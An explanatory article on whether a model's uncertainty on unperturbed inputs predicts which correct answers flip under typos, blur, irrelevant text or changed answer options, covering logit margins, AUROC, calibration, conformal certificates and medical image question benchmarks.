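# Can a model's uncertainty on ordinary inputs predict which of its answers will fail when the inputs change?

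## What does it mean to predict a failure before the input changes?

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a model's answers a score that indicates how much a user should trust it. Researchers have mostly used these scores to catch mistakes a model has already made. A score computed on the original input might also predict which correct answers will become wrong when someone misspells a word, blurs the picture or adds an answer option.

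Suppose a language model answers two four-option questions correctly, giving one answer a probability of 55% and the other 98%. A user then retypes both questions and makes a typo in each. Most people would predict that the 98% answer is more likely to stay correct. The typo is a perturbation, a controlled change to one input, and the question before the typo is the unperturbed input. The baseline uncertainty is an uncertainty score computed on the unperturbed input. If the typo turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, the answer has flipped, and it was a fragile prediction with respect to that typo. So people who favor the 98% answer are predicting that low baseline uncertainty goes with few flips.

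### From logits to confidence

A classifier gives every possible answer a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to every logit doesn't change them. These logits would produce the two answers above.

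| | Logits (A, B, C, D) | Probabilities | Top probability | Margin in logits | Margin in probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant answer | 2.4, 1.8, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Firm answer | 6.0, 1.6, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.98, 0.012, 0.005, 0.002 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

Most people use "a model's confidence" to mean the top probability. The margin is the gap between the top answer and the runner-up, measured in either logits or probabilities. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and about 1.39 when four options are equally likely.

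The measures agree on these two answers, but they can disagree. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.44, 0.005 and 0.005 on one question, and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 on another. The top probability is the same. Entropy is 0.74 on the first question and 1.18 on the second, so by entropy the model is more uncertain on the second. The probability margin is 0.11 on the first and 0.40 on the second, so by margin it is more uncertain on the first. The margin looks like the more natural measure for predicting flips, because a perturbation can overturn an answer only by moving the logits far enough to close the gap, as Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that entropy is high both when the question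 is ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two.

A language model does the same calculation with many more options, assigning a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and applying softmax to all of them. For multiple-choice questions, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found the token containing the answer letter in each response and recorded its probability. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes applying softmax to the logits of the option letters alone. This can raise the top probability, because other tokens no longer take a share, but it doesn't change the logit margin between two letters.

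Longer answers call for other scores. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight. Token-likelihood scores use the average negative log-probability of all the tokens in the response, that of the least likely token, or that of the chosen letter alone. Agreement scores measure how often several samples of the response give the same answer. The paper used ten samples, so if seven pick B, the uncertainty is 0.3. Semantic entropy, a related score, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Embedding scores use a separate encoder to turn each sample into a point in space, then measure how widely the points scatter.

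One can also ask the model how sure it is. The choice of method often depends on whether one has access to the model's internals. Of the 27 methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need logits or other internal states, which restricts them to open models, and the other 11 work from the generated text.

### Four outcomes and three questions

When a question is perturbed, a correct answer can stay correct or become incorrect, and an incorrect answer can stay incorrect or become correct, perhaps by luck. Ten invented cases include all four outcomes.

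| Case | Confidence before | Answer before | Answer after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | correct | correct | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.96 | correct | correct | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | wrong | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.91 | correct | correct | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.86 | correct | correct | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.80 | correct | wrong | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.74 | correct | wrong | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.68 | correct | correct | 0.70 |
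| 9 | 0.58 | wrong | correct | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.55 | correct | wrong | 0.58 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a net loss of two correct answers. Three answers went from right to wrong, but case 9 went from wrong to right and offset one of them. This is a good reason to count the outcomes of individual cases instead of comparing accuracies.

One can now put three separate questions to the same confidence scores.

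| Question | Answers it uses | What to compare | Result in the ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection: is this answer wrong now? | all ten | confidence before, in wrong and in correct answers | 0.76 against 0.81 |
| Uncertainty response: does uncertainty rise after the change? | all ten | average confidence before and after | 0.80 both times, while accuracy falls by 20 points |
| Flip prediction: does uncertainty now predict a later flip? | the eight correct before | confidence before, in flipped and in stable answers | 0.70 against 0.88 |

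The flip-prediction row leaves out the two answers that were wrong before the input changed. Including them could make a score look better at predicting flips just because it correlates with existing errors.

This invented model does badly on error detection and fails on uncertainty response, so a hospital or bank would have reason to discard its scores. Yet among its correct answers, the scores predict fairly well which ones will flip when the input changes. Conversely, a model that gave 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.5 to every wrong one would be perfect at error detection but useless for predicting flips, because all its correct answers would have the same score.

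Such splits occur in real models. When Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical image questions, accuracy collapsed but confidence hardly changed. Uncertainty on the original questions had still carried some information about which answers would fail.

Most of the older literature concerns error detection, where the uncertainty signal reflects more than how hard the question is. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked a small vision-language model to judge contrast, size or shape in pictures. They held the objective difficulty fixed and varied only irrelevant details, such as where the elements sat in the image. Among equally hard pictures, answers with a larger logit gap were still more often correct. This matters for flip prediction too, because a score that only separated hard questions from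 easy ones would add little to a list of hard questions.

### One input or a whole population

A distribution shift is a change in the population of inputs a model receives, compared with the data people built or tested it on, whereas a typo changes a single input. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such shifts in prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small open models on prompts from one period, user group or place, tested them on prompts from another, and compared their responses with those of models trained on the matching population. The models trained on a different population lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group differed.

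That is a large effect, but the study can't identify flips. The new users' prompts are not edited versions of the old users' prompts, so there is no "before" answer to compare with each "after" answer. The study can show that a model does worse on a new population, but not which correct answers became wrong. Perturbation experiments can show which answers depend on a detail of wording or image, but not how often that detail will vary among next year's users or how the model will handle requests that have no counterpart in the old data.

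Some experiments fall in between. Applying the same blur to every image in a test set, for example, creates an artificial shift in which each blurred image can still be paired with its original. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this with 16 types of distortion at five strengths each in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, now the classic study of uncertainty response. Confidence that they had adjusted to match accuracy on ordinary images matched it less closely as the distortions grew stronger, although they had hoped uncertainty would rise as accuracy fell. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, held up best under the stronger distortions.

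Artificial changes may not represent natural ones well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to new, unedited images. One exception was that classifiers made robust to tiny adversarial changes to pixels also did better on neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), however, reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Both papers compare the accuracy of whole models, and neither tests whether the uncertainty of a single answer predicts its failure. Successfully predicting which answers will flip when typos are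 added therefore, at best, suggests that the same predictions would work on inputs from a new population.

### Ranking and calibration

Averages such as 0.70 against 0.88 are a crude summary, so researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten cases contain three flipped and five stable answers, which makes 15 pairs. Case 10 was more uncertain than all five stable answers, and cases 6 and 7 were each more uncertain than four, so the AUROC is 13 out of 15, or 0.87. The same calculation for error detection, which compares the two wrong answers with the eight correct ones, gives 9 out of 16, or 0.56.

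Unlike AUROC, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) takes into account how rare flips are. A common way to compute it is to rank the initially correct answers from most to least uncertain, find the share of answers so far that have flipped at each flip, and average those shares. Among the eight initially correct answers here, the flips are in places one, three and four, so the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. An AUPRC is close to meaningless without its chance level, which is the share of flips among the eight answers, 3/8 or 0.375.

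*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using only the top softmax probability to detect errors, and a decade later this baseline is still hard to beat.

| Image task | Share of answers wrong (chance AUPRC) | AUROC | AUPRC for errors | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.017 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
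| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The 100-class task has the worst AUROC, and it has the best AUPRC only because errors are common there. The digit task's AUPRC is much stronger relative to chance. Its score of 0.48 is 28 times its chance level, while the 100-class task's 0.62 is three times its own.

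The last column of that table concerns calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Wrong answers with an average confidence of 86% do not alone prove a mismatch, since even a calibrated model gets some confident answers wrong, but they show how little one can infer from a single probability. Average confidence across the ten cases is 0.80, which matches the accuracy of 80%, but the two don't match within either half of the cases. Average confidence is 0.93 in cases 1 to 5 and 0.67 in cases 6 to 10, while each half is 80% correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence. Here it is 0 with one bin and 0.13 with two, an extreme example of the sensitivity to binning that Gillis and Trappenberg warn about.

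A model can rank its answers well without being well calibrated. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a model that always assigns 0.9 confidence when right and 0.8 when wrong is badly calibrated, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Across the 14 chat models they tested, the more accurate ones had better AUROC for detecting errors (correlation 0.83), while calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy.

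The gap persists in much stronger systems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of resolving each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the average stated chance was 62%, but the model resolved only nine, about 10%. The stated chances were far too high (ECE 0.51) but still useful for ranking the problems (AUROC 0.71). The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

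Stated confidence can also vary too little to be of much use in ranking answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence between 90 and 100 for almost every answer, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time. Repeated sampling is the usual remedy, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that on open-ended questions it improved on a single stated confidence in most settings. But in one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement among ten samples did better than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash (AUROC 0.81 against 0.79) and worse for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.73 against 0.81). All of these figures are for error detection, so they don't show which score would best predict flips.

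A common repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number fitted on held-out data. Kalita and Singh write that it does not change how inputs rank by top probability, but strictly that holds only when there are two options. The close contest and the scattered field from earlier both had a top probability of 0.55, and halving all the logits lowers it to 0.48 for the close contest and 0.39 for the scattered field.

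Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score gives the probability that an answer is right on the unperturbed input, not the probability that it will flip. Three of the four correct answers among cases 6 to 10 flipped, which doesn't contradict their average confidence of 0.69. The number of flips also depends on the strength of the perturbation, so a milder edit might have flipped none of the four and a stronger one all of them, with the same baseline scores.

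## Why should an uncertain answer be easier to overturn?

An uncertain answer's logit is only slightly higher than the runner-up's, so a small change in the logits can put the runner-up ahead. Kalita and Singh show that, for any classifier and any perturbation, an answer can flip only if its logit margin is at most √2 (about 1.41) times the size of the displacement, which is the change the perturbation causes in the logits. Here and below, a flip is any change of answer, whether or not the first answer was correct.

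### How far the logits have to move

The hesitant answer from earlier had logits of 2.4, 1.8, 0.7 and 0.0 for options A to D. Suppose a typo changes all four, adding $\Delta_A$ to the logit of A, $\Delta_B$ to that of B, and so on. A leads B by 0.6, so B catches up only if it gains at least 0.6 on A. C would have to gain 1.7 and D 2.4. Whichever option ends up on top, it must gain at least the margin, because no option starts closer to the leader than the runner-up. Write $\gamma$ for the margin, $y$ for the original answer and $j$ for the option that overtakes it. Then

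$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_y \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_y|$$

The size of the whole displacement, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2$ is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$, since the second minus the first is $(a-b)^2$, which can't be negative. So the two changes on the right add up to at most √2 times the square root of their summed squares. Including the squared changes of the other options can only increase that sum, which gives

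$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Flipping the hesitant answer therefore takes a displacement of at least 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. Flipping the firm answer, which had a margin of 4.4, takes at least 3.1. The minimum for the hesitant answer can't be set any higher, because taking 0.3 off A and adding 0.3 to B is a displacement of exactly 0.6/√2 and makes the two equal, which Kalita and Singh count as a flip.

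A large displacement doesn't always flip the answer, though. Adding ten to all four logits is a displacement of 20, but it leaves the answer unchanged. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition: ties aside, the answer changes if and only if some rival gains more on the leader than it trailed by. But checking this condition requires the logits after the change, so it can't be used to predict a flip.

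The inequality has an older relative. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses a network's Lipschitz constant, a cap on how far the logits can move per unit of change in the input, to guarantee that no sufficiently small perturbation flips an answer. That constant is hard to calculate for a large network, and the size of a change in the input can be a poor guide to its effect anyway. Among Kalita and Singh's small photographs, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as a 10% increase in brightness did, yet it flipped 21.7% of answers and the brightness change only 2.8%. (A separate line of work, including Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, looks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the answer, which is a different distance from the logit margin.)

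### What the margin leaves out

The output on the unperturbed input gives the margin but not the displacement. Measuring the displacement requires running the model on the perturbed input, and that run already shows whether the answer flipped. Forecasting flips from the margin alone therefore relies on assumptions about displacements that haven't been measured. It is likely to work well when the displacements are small compared with the spread of margins, similar from one input to the next, and without a common direction.

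Whether a margin is small depends on the size of the model's displacements, because logits have no natural unit. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten would multiply its margins and displacements by ten, and the same answers would flip. So a margin of 4 may be very safe in one model and fragile in another.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, works out what happens when the bet is good. Suppose that a change is as likely to widen a margin as to narrow it, that its effect doesn't depend on the margin, and that it is small. Then the share of answers that flip is roughly

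$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{density of margins near zero}) \times (\text{average size of the margin's change})$$

If 10% of answers have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average change is 0.2, then 2% of answers have margins smaller than the average change. The change pushes half of those toward a different answer, so about 1% flip. On this account, a model's flip rate depends almost entirely on how many of its answers have small margins.

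Felicio tested the account by changing the models instead of their inputs, mostly by compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely or removes some of them. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered copies, the change narrowed the margin for a median of 50.4% of the most fragile predictions. So these changes did not consistently favor or disfavor the leading token.

The role of the margin is easier to see when the changes are even smaller. Du and colleagues ran a small language model on 100 maths problems in each of two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently. The written solutions diverged on 59 problems. The researchers compared the step where each pair of solutions first split with matched steps from the other 41 problems.

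| | Where the solutions split | Where they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the displacement | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Average logit margin | 0.04 | 5.7 |

The displacement was, if anything, slightly smaller where the solutions split. The inequality can also be loose. At the steps where no flip happened, √2 times the average displacement of 5.6 is 7.9, which is more than the average margin of 5.7, so on these averages the inequality wouldn't rule out a flip. The displacement is spread over all 32,000 tokens the model can choose from. Each logit moves by only about 0.026, so the gap between the two leading tokens rarely changes much.

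*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same concentration for another change that leaves the input alone, processing 32 texts together instead of one at a time. This changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them in the group with the smallest margins, which held 4.3% of the steps. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed nothing. A small margin is necessary for a small change to flip the top token, but it is far from sufficient, since about 96% of the top tokens in that group stayed the same.

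### Three margins under three kinds of change

Typos, blur and irrelevant text can move logits much further than rounding does. We can see the problem this causes in a simple model where three answers to a two-option question have margins of 0.2, 1.5 and 4. A perturbation adds a normally distributed random amount to an answer's margin, and the answer flips if the result is below zero.

In the first case, the random amount has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer with margin 1.5 flips only if the draw is below −1.5, which happens 6.7% of the time. In the second case, the standard deviation is 5. In the third, it is 1 again, but every margin also shifts 3 units towards the other option.

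| Margin before | Small random change | Large random change | Small random change plus a push of 3 against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 48% | 99.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 38% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 21% | 16% |
| AUROC of the margin for flips, if the three are equally common | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The large random change makes the ranking worse because luck now matters more than the starting margin. The push keeps the three answers in order and even raises the AUROC, because its size happens to fall between the middle margin and the largest one. But suppose someone tested the model under small random changes and decided to trust any answer with a margin above 1. Of the answers that pass, 3.3% flip under the small random change and 55% under the push. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves only the firmest answer, but its chance of flipping still rises from 0.003% to 16%. A strong enough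 push flips every answer, so no threshold helps.

So a directed change can ruin a threshold while leaving the ranking alone, and a good AUROC wouldn't warn anyone about it.

The ranking also gets worse when the push favours one option. Suppose it goes 3 units towards "no" whatever the model's original answer, and half of the original answers are "yes". A "yes" with a margin of 4 flips 16% of the time, while a "no" with a margin of 0.2 flips 0.07% of the time. The AUROC over all the answers drops to 0.71. In this case, one needs to know which answer the model gave as well as the size of its margin.

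### Changes that push one way

This happens with irrelevant text. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four models that read both images and text yes/no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They measured the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it is negative when the model answers "no". A straight line described the effect well:

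$$\text{margin with the passage} \approx a \times \text{margin without it} + b$$

For two of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, $a$ was between 0.48 and 0.62 and $b$ between −0.92 and −1.61 across four benchmarks. The passage roughly halved the margin and then shifted it towards "no". On questions about whether an object was in the picture, LLaVA had $a = 0.55$ and $b = -1.05$. With these values, a "yes" with a margin of 1 becomes a "no" at −0.5, while a "no" at −1 becomes a firmer "no" at −1.6. A "yes" stays a "yes" only if its margin is above about 1.9.

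Large margins lose more than small ones in absolute terms. A "yes" with a margin of 8 loses about 4.7 and one with a margin of 1 loses 1.5, so the displacement isn't similar across inputs. The ranking among "yes" answers still holds, because the larger margin ends up at 3.4, well ahead of the smaller one. Wang and colleagues found that flips were most common among answers with small margins, across models and benchmarks.

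The passage usually did more damage when introduced as a caption "possibly related" to the image. The push towards "no" stayed about the same, but the margins shrank further ($a$ was smaller), so an answer needed a larger original margin to stay "yes". On one benchmark, the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers that flipped rose from 4.3% to 42.0%, and the share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly every flip must have been from "yes" to "no". The shift wasn't always towards "no". On another benchmark, LLaVA answered "yes" slightly more often with the passage than without, which a line with a negative $b$ doesn't explain.

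Changes to images can also push a model's answers toward a particular class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) tested a tumour classifier, trained on tissue images from one hospital, on images from others. At one of these hospitals it labelled 85.0% of the images "normal", when 49.6% were. At another it labelled 62.8% "normal", when 49.8% were. A photo classifier with 1,000 classes labelled 25.5% of images in heavy fog as geysers, although geysers made up 0.2% of them. Moderate random noise did not push answers toward one class in this way. The hospital images have no versions from before the change, so we can't count how many answers flipped. But at the hospital where 85.0% of images were labelled "normal", a "tumour" answer would plausibly have been much easier to overturn than a "normal" one with the same margin.

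Random pixel noise can consistently shift a classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers from which its last layer computes logits, in one direction. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of clean images with those of heavily noisy copies. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between a noisy image and its clean original averaged −0.44. Subtracting one shared vector from all the noisy embeddings raised the average to 0.51, so a good part of the shift was common to all the images, even though the noise in each was different.

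The shared movement probably doesn't cause most of the damage. When Murphy and colleagues estimated the movement from 64 corrupted images and removed it, accuracy over a range of corruptions rose from 55.6% to 59.2%, which leaves most of the errors in place. Their estimate was rough, however, so the movement may cause more of the damage than this result suggests.

Very unfamiliar inputs may push a model's predictions in a common direction. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often move towards one fixed output as inputs get further from the training data, and that output is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. If so, the margin should predict failures less well as the shift gets larger, and answers that differ from that output should fail most often.

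### How the account does on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh's experiments use mild changes, under which uncertain answers should be more likely to fail than confident ones. They used two datasets of small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), one of landscapes and buildings (Intel-Scene), and one of retinal scans (OCTMNIST). Their six perturbations were a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression.

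The most relevant tests used four convolutional networks, an older design for images, and three vision transformers. All seven were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new final layer for each dataset. They ran each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 84 runs of 1,000 images each. They also studied 14 networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, a wider set of 13 models, some small ensembles, and several fine-tuned versions, mainly to test whether trying perturbations detects errors better than using the model's confidence.

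An image's perturbation consistency is the share of the six perturbations under which the model kept its answer. Its rank correlation with the logit margin was between 0.40 and 0.68, with a mean of 0.55 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Answers with larger margins tended to be more stable, as the account predicts, but the relation is moderate. The correlation is limited partly because six perturbations allow only seven different scores, and most images tie at the top score because the model kept most of its answers under all six.

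The correlation also includes images that the models got wrong from the start, so it doesn't cleanly measure how well the margin predicts fragile predictions. When Kalita and Singh held the top softmax probability fixed, the correlation between margin and consistency fell to a mean of 0.07. In these experiments, the logit margin added little information beyond plain confidence, though it may be the natural quantity to use in the proof.

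Among the convolutional networks, how far an image moves seems unrelated to its margin, since the rank correlation between the two was −0.02. If uncertain images moved further, the margin would predict flips for a second reason, and if firm images moved further, that movement would counteract their larger margins. Images may still move by different amounts, but one can't tell from the margin which will move most.

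Kalita and Singh also tested whether the displacement contains information about correctness that the margin lacks. They sorted the images of each run into ten equal groups by margin. Within each group that had at least five correct and five incorrect answers, they checked whether the incorrect ones had moved further. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs, as expected from chance.

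This result suggests that mild perturbations move the logits of right and wrong answers about equally far. Together with the near-zero correlation, it supports Kalita and Singh's conclusion that the images that flip under such perturbations are mostly those with small margins. But the test was about telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and it doesn't show that displacement is irrelevant to flips. If two answers have the same margin, the one whose logits move further has more opportunity to flip.

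### A certificate that an answer won't flip

The inequality can also provide a guarantee if we know roughly how large displacements tend to be. Kalita and Singh estimate their size with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use measurements on one sample to set error limits for new cases. With 1,000 calibration images, their procedure at the 5% level works as follows.

1. Apply the six perturbations to each calibration image, find the largest displacement, and multiply it by √2. The result is the largest margin that any of the six could possibly have overturned.
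2. Sort the 1,000 results and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold.

Certifying a new image doesn't require perturbing it or labeling the calibration images. If a certified image's answer flips, its √2-scaled displacement must be at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. Only 50 of the 1,001 possible ranks for the new image are above the 951st, so this happens at most 50 times in 1,001, just under 5%.

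The last step assumes exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally explains as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption would hold if we shuffled all 1,001 images and set one aside as the new one, but not if we calibrated on sharp images and then certified blurred ones. It is already doubtful for Kalita and Singh's retinal data, because their calibration and test images contained different mixes of diseases.

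These are the results over the 84 runs.

| Level | Images certified | Images certified that then flipped, as a share of all images | The same in the worst run | Accuracy on certified and on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% and 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% and 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% and 81.4% |

No run violated the guarantee at any level. But the guarantee only limits how often an image is both certified and flips, which is weaker than limiting how often certified images flip. With 23.2% of images certified, about 22% of those could flip within the 5% limit. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the procedure certified only 1.2% of images, so the limit would have held even if all of them had flipped.

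At the 5% level, the answer flipped for only about one certified image in a thousand, far fewer than the guarantee allows. The procedure is so cautious because it assumes that the whole displacement reduces the answer's margin, which is rarely true. The same caution makes the inequality a poor estimate of how often answers flip. When Kalita and Singh used it to calculate upper limits on flip rates from the margin, the limits were typically four to five times the observed rates.

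A more cautious certificate also covers fewer images. At the 5% level, the share of images certified ranged from the 1.2% mentioned above to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, whose margins were large compared with their displacements. A user of the model with 1.2% coverage would learn almost nothing from the certificate about most images.

With the threshold kept from clean CIFAR-10 images, the procedure certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs. The 23.2% average isn't a fair comparison because it includes much easier datasets. None of the certified corrupted images flipped under the six mild perturbations. These were applied on top of the corruption, so the result doesn't show that a certificate issued for a clean image would still hold after that image was corrupted.

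The certificate failed safely in this case because fewer corrupted images had margins large enough to pass, but the mathematics doesn't ensure that. A shift that made displacements larger without changing margins would let through answers for which the old threshold is no longer valid. Calibration needs no labels, so one could set a new threshold with images from the new population, but only after the inputs have changed.

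## Does uncertainty predict which medical image answers break?

Uncertainty predicts which answers break moderately well. Fazla and colleagues had models answer questions about medical images, then changed the answer options and checked which correct answers became wrong. In a typical model, their most useful uncertainty score was higher for a flipped answer than for a stable one about 80% of the time when they added an option, and about two-thirds of the time when they removed the correct option.

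### Two changes to the same question

Kalita and Singh altered the pictures slightly, whereas Fazla and colleagues altered only the list of answer options. They took 1,680 questions from GMAI-MMBench, a benchmark that pools 284 medical datasets. The sample had 210 questions for each of eight imaging types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, microscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), dermoscopy (magnified skin) and fundus photography (the back of the eye).

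One question asks how severe the eye disease in an image is. If the correct answer is "mild", the two changes work like this.

| Version | Options | Correct answer | A correct answer flips if the model now picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no disease, mild, very severe, advanced | mild | (not applicable) |
| Option added | the same four, plus "none of the options is correct" | mild | anything except "mild" |
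| Correct option replaced | no disease, "none of the options is correct", very severe, advanced | none | any of the other three |

The researchers tested 12 vision-language models, which read both images and text. Eleven were open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including two MedGemma models that Google built for medicine, and the twelfth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. For each question, they shuffled the options into four orders and sampled ten responses per order.

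The most useful of the eight uncertainty scores was one of the simplest, the negative log-probability of the letter the model chose (called the letter score here). An answer with a probability of 55% scores 0.60, and one with a probability of 98% scores 0.02. Agreement and semantic entropy give similar results on multiple-choice questions because both depend on how often the samples pick the same option. PRO is an entropy computed from the probabilities of the sampled responses.

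### Uncertainty hardly reacts when the correct option disappears

The first hypothesis, about uncertainty response, was that when a change makes a model less accurate, its uncertainty should rise by a similar amount, so that a user can still tell how far to trust it.

These results are for four of the models, with agreement among the samples as the measure of uncertainty. Adding an option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The hypothesis failed when the correct option was replaced, which lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

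| Model | Option added: accuracy | Option added: uncertainty | Correct option replaced: accuracy | Correct option replaced: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −6.5 | +22.1 | −12.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −6.8 | +18.3 | −15.6 | +11.3 |
| Molmo-72B | −0.8 | +4.8 | −27.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.5 | +4.0 | −32.7 | −1.5 |

In all four models, uncertainty rose more when the researchers added an option than when they replaced the correct one, even though adding an option did less damage to accuracy. An extra option gives the sampled answers one more way to differ, whether or not the model has become less reliable. Some scores changed for reasons even less related to accuracy. Molmo-7B's letter score fell by 24.1 points when the researchers added an option, which barely changed its accuracy, and by 28.3 points when they replaced the correct option, which made its accuracy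 collapse.

Because uncertainty stayed about the same, calibration error rose by roughly as much as accuracy fell. LLaVA-v1.6-7B lost 19.3 points of accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 18.8 to 21.7 points, depending on the uncertainty score. The ECE values don't mean much, since most of these scores aren't probabilities. Fazla and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, using 1,000 other questions to set the top of the scale. But the failure is also visible in the average uncertainties, without rescaling.

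The scores also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For one of the embedding scores on Molmo-7B, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.55 to about 0.14, far worse than chance. The only correct answer was now "none of the options is correct". The model rarely chose it, and when it did, its responses varied more than when it was wrong, so a doctor who reviewed the most uncertain answers first would tend to check the correct ones before the errors.

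Earlier studies found versions of this failure. Kadavath and colleagues tested language models with "none of the above" options in 2022. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) criticizes that work for using entire datasets without treating variability as a possible confounding factor. Its own experiments replaced the correct option with "none of the above", and no model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose it more than 48.5% of the time, even after seeing examples in which it was the right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on ordinary ones. In medicine, *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 language models gave confident answers to exam questions even when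 the correct option was missing.

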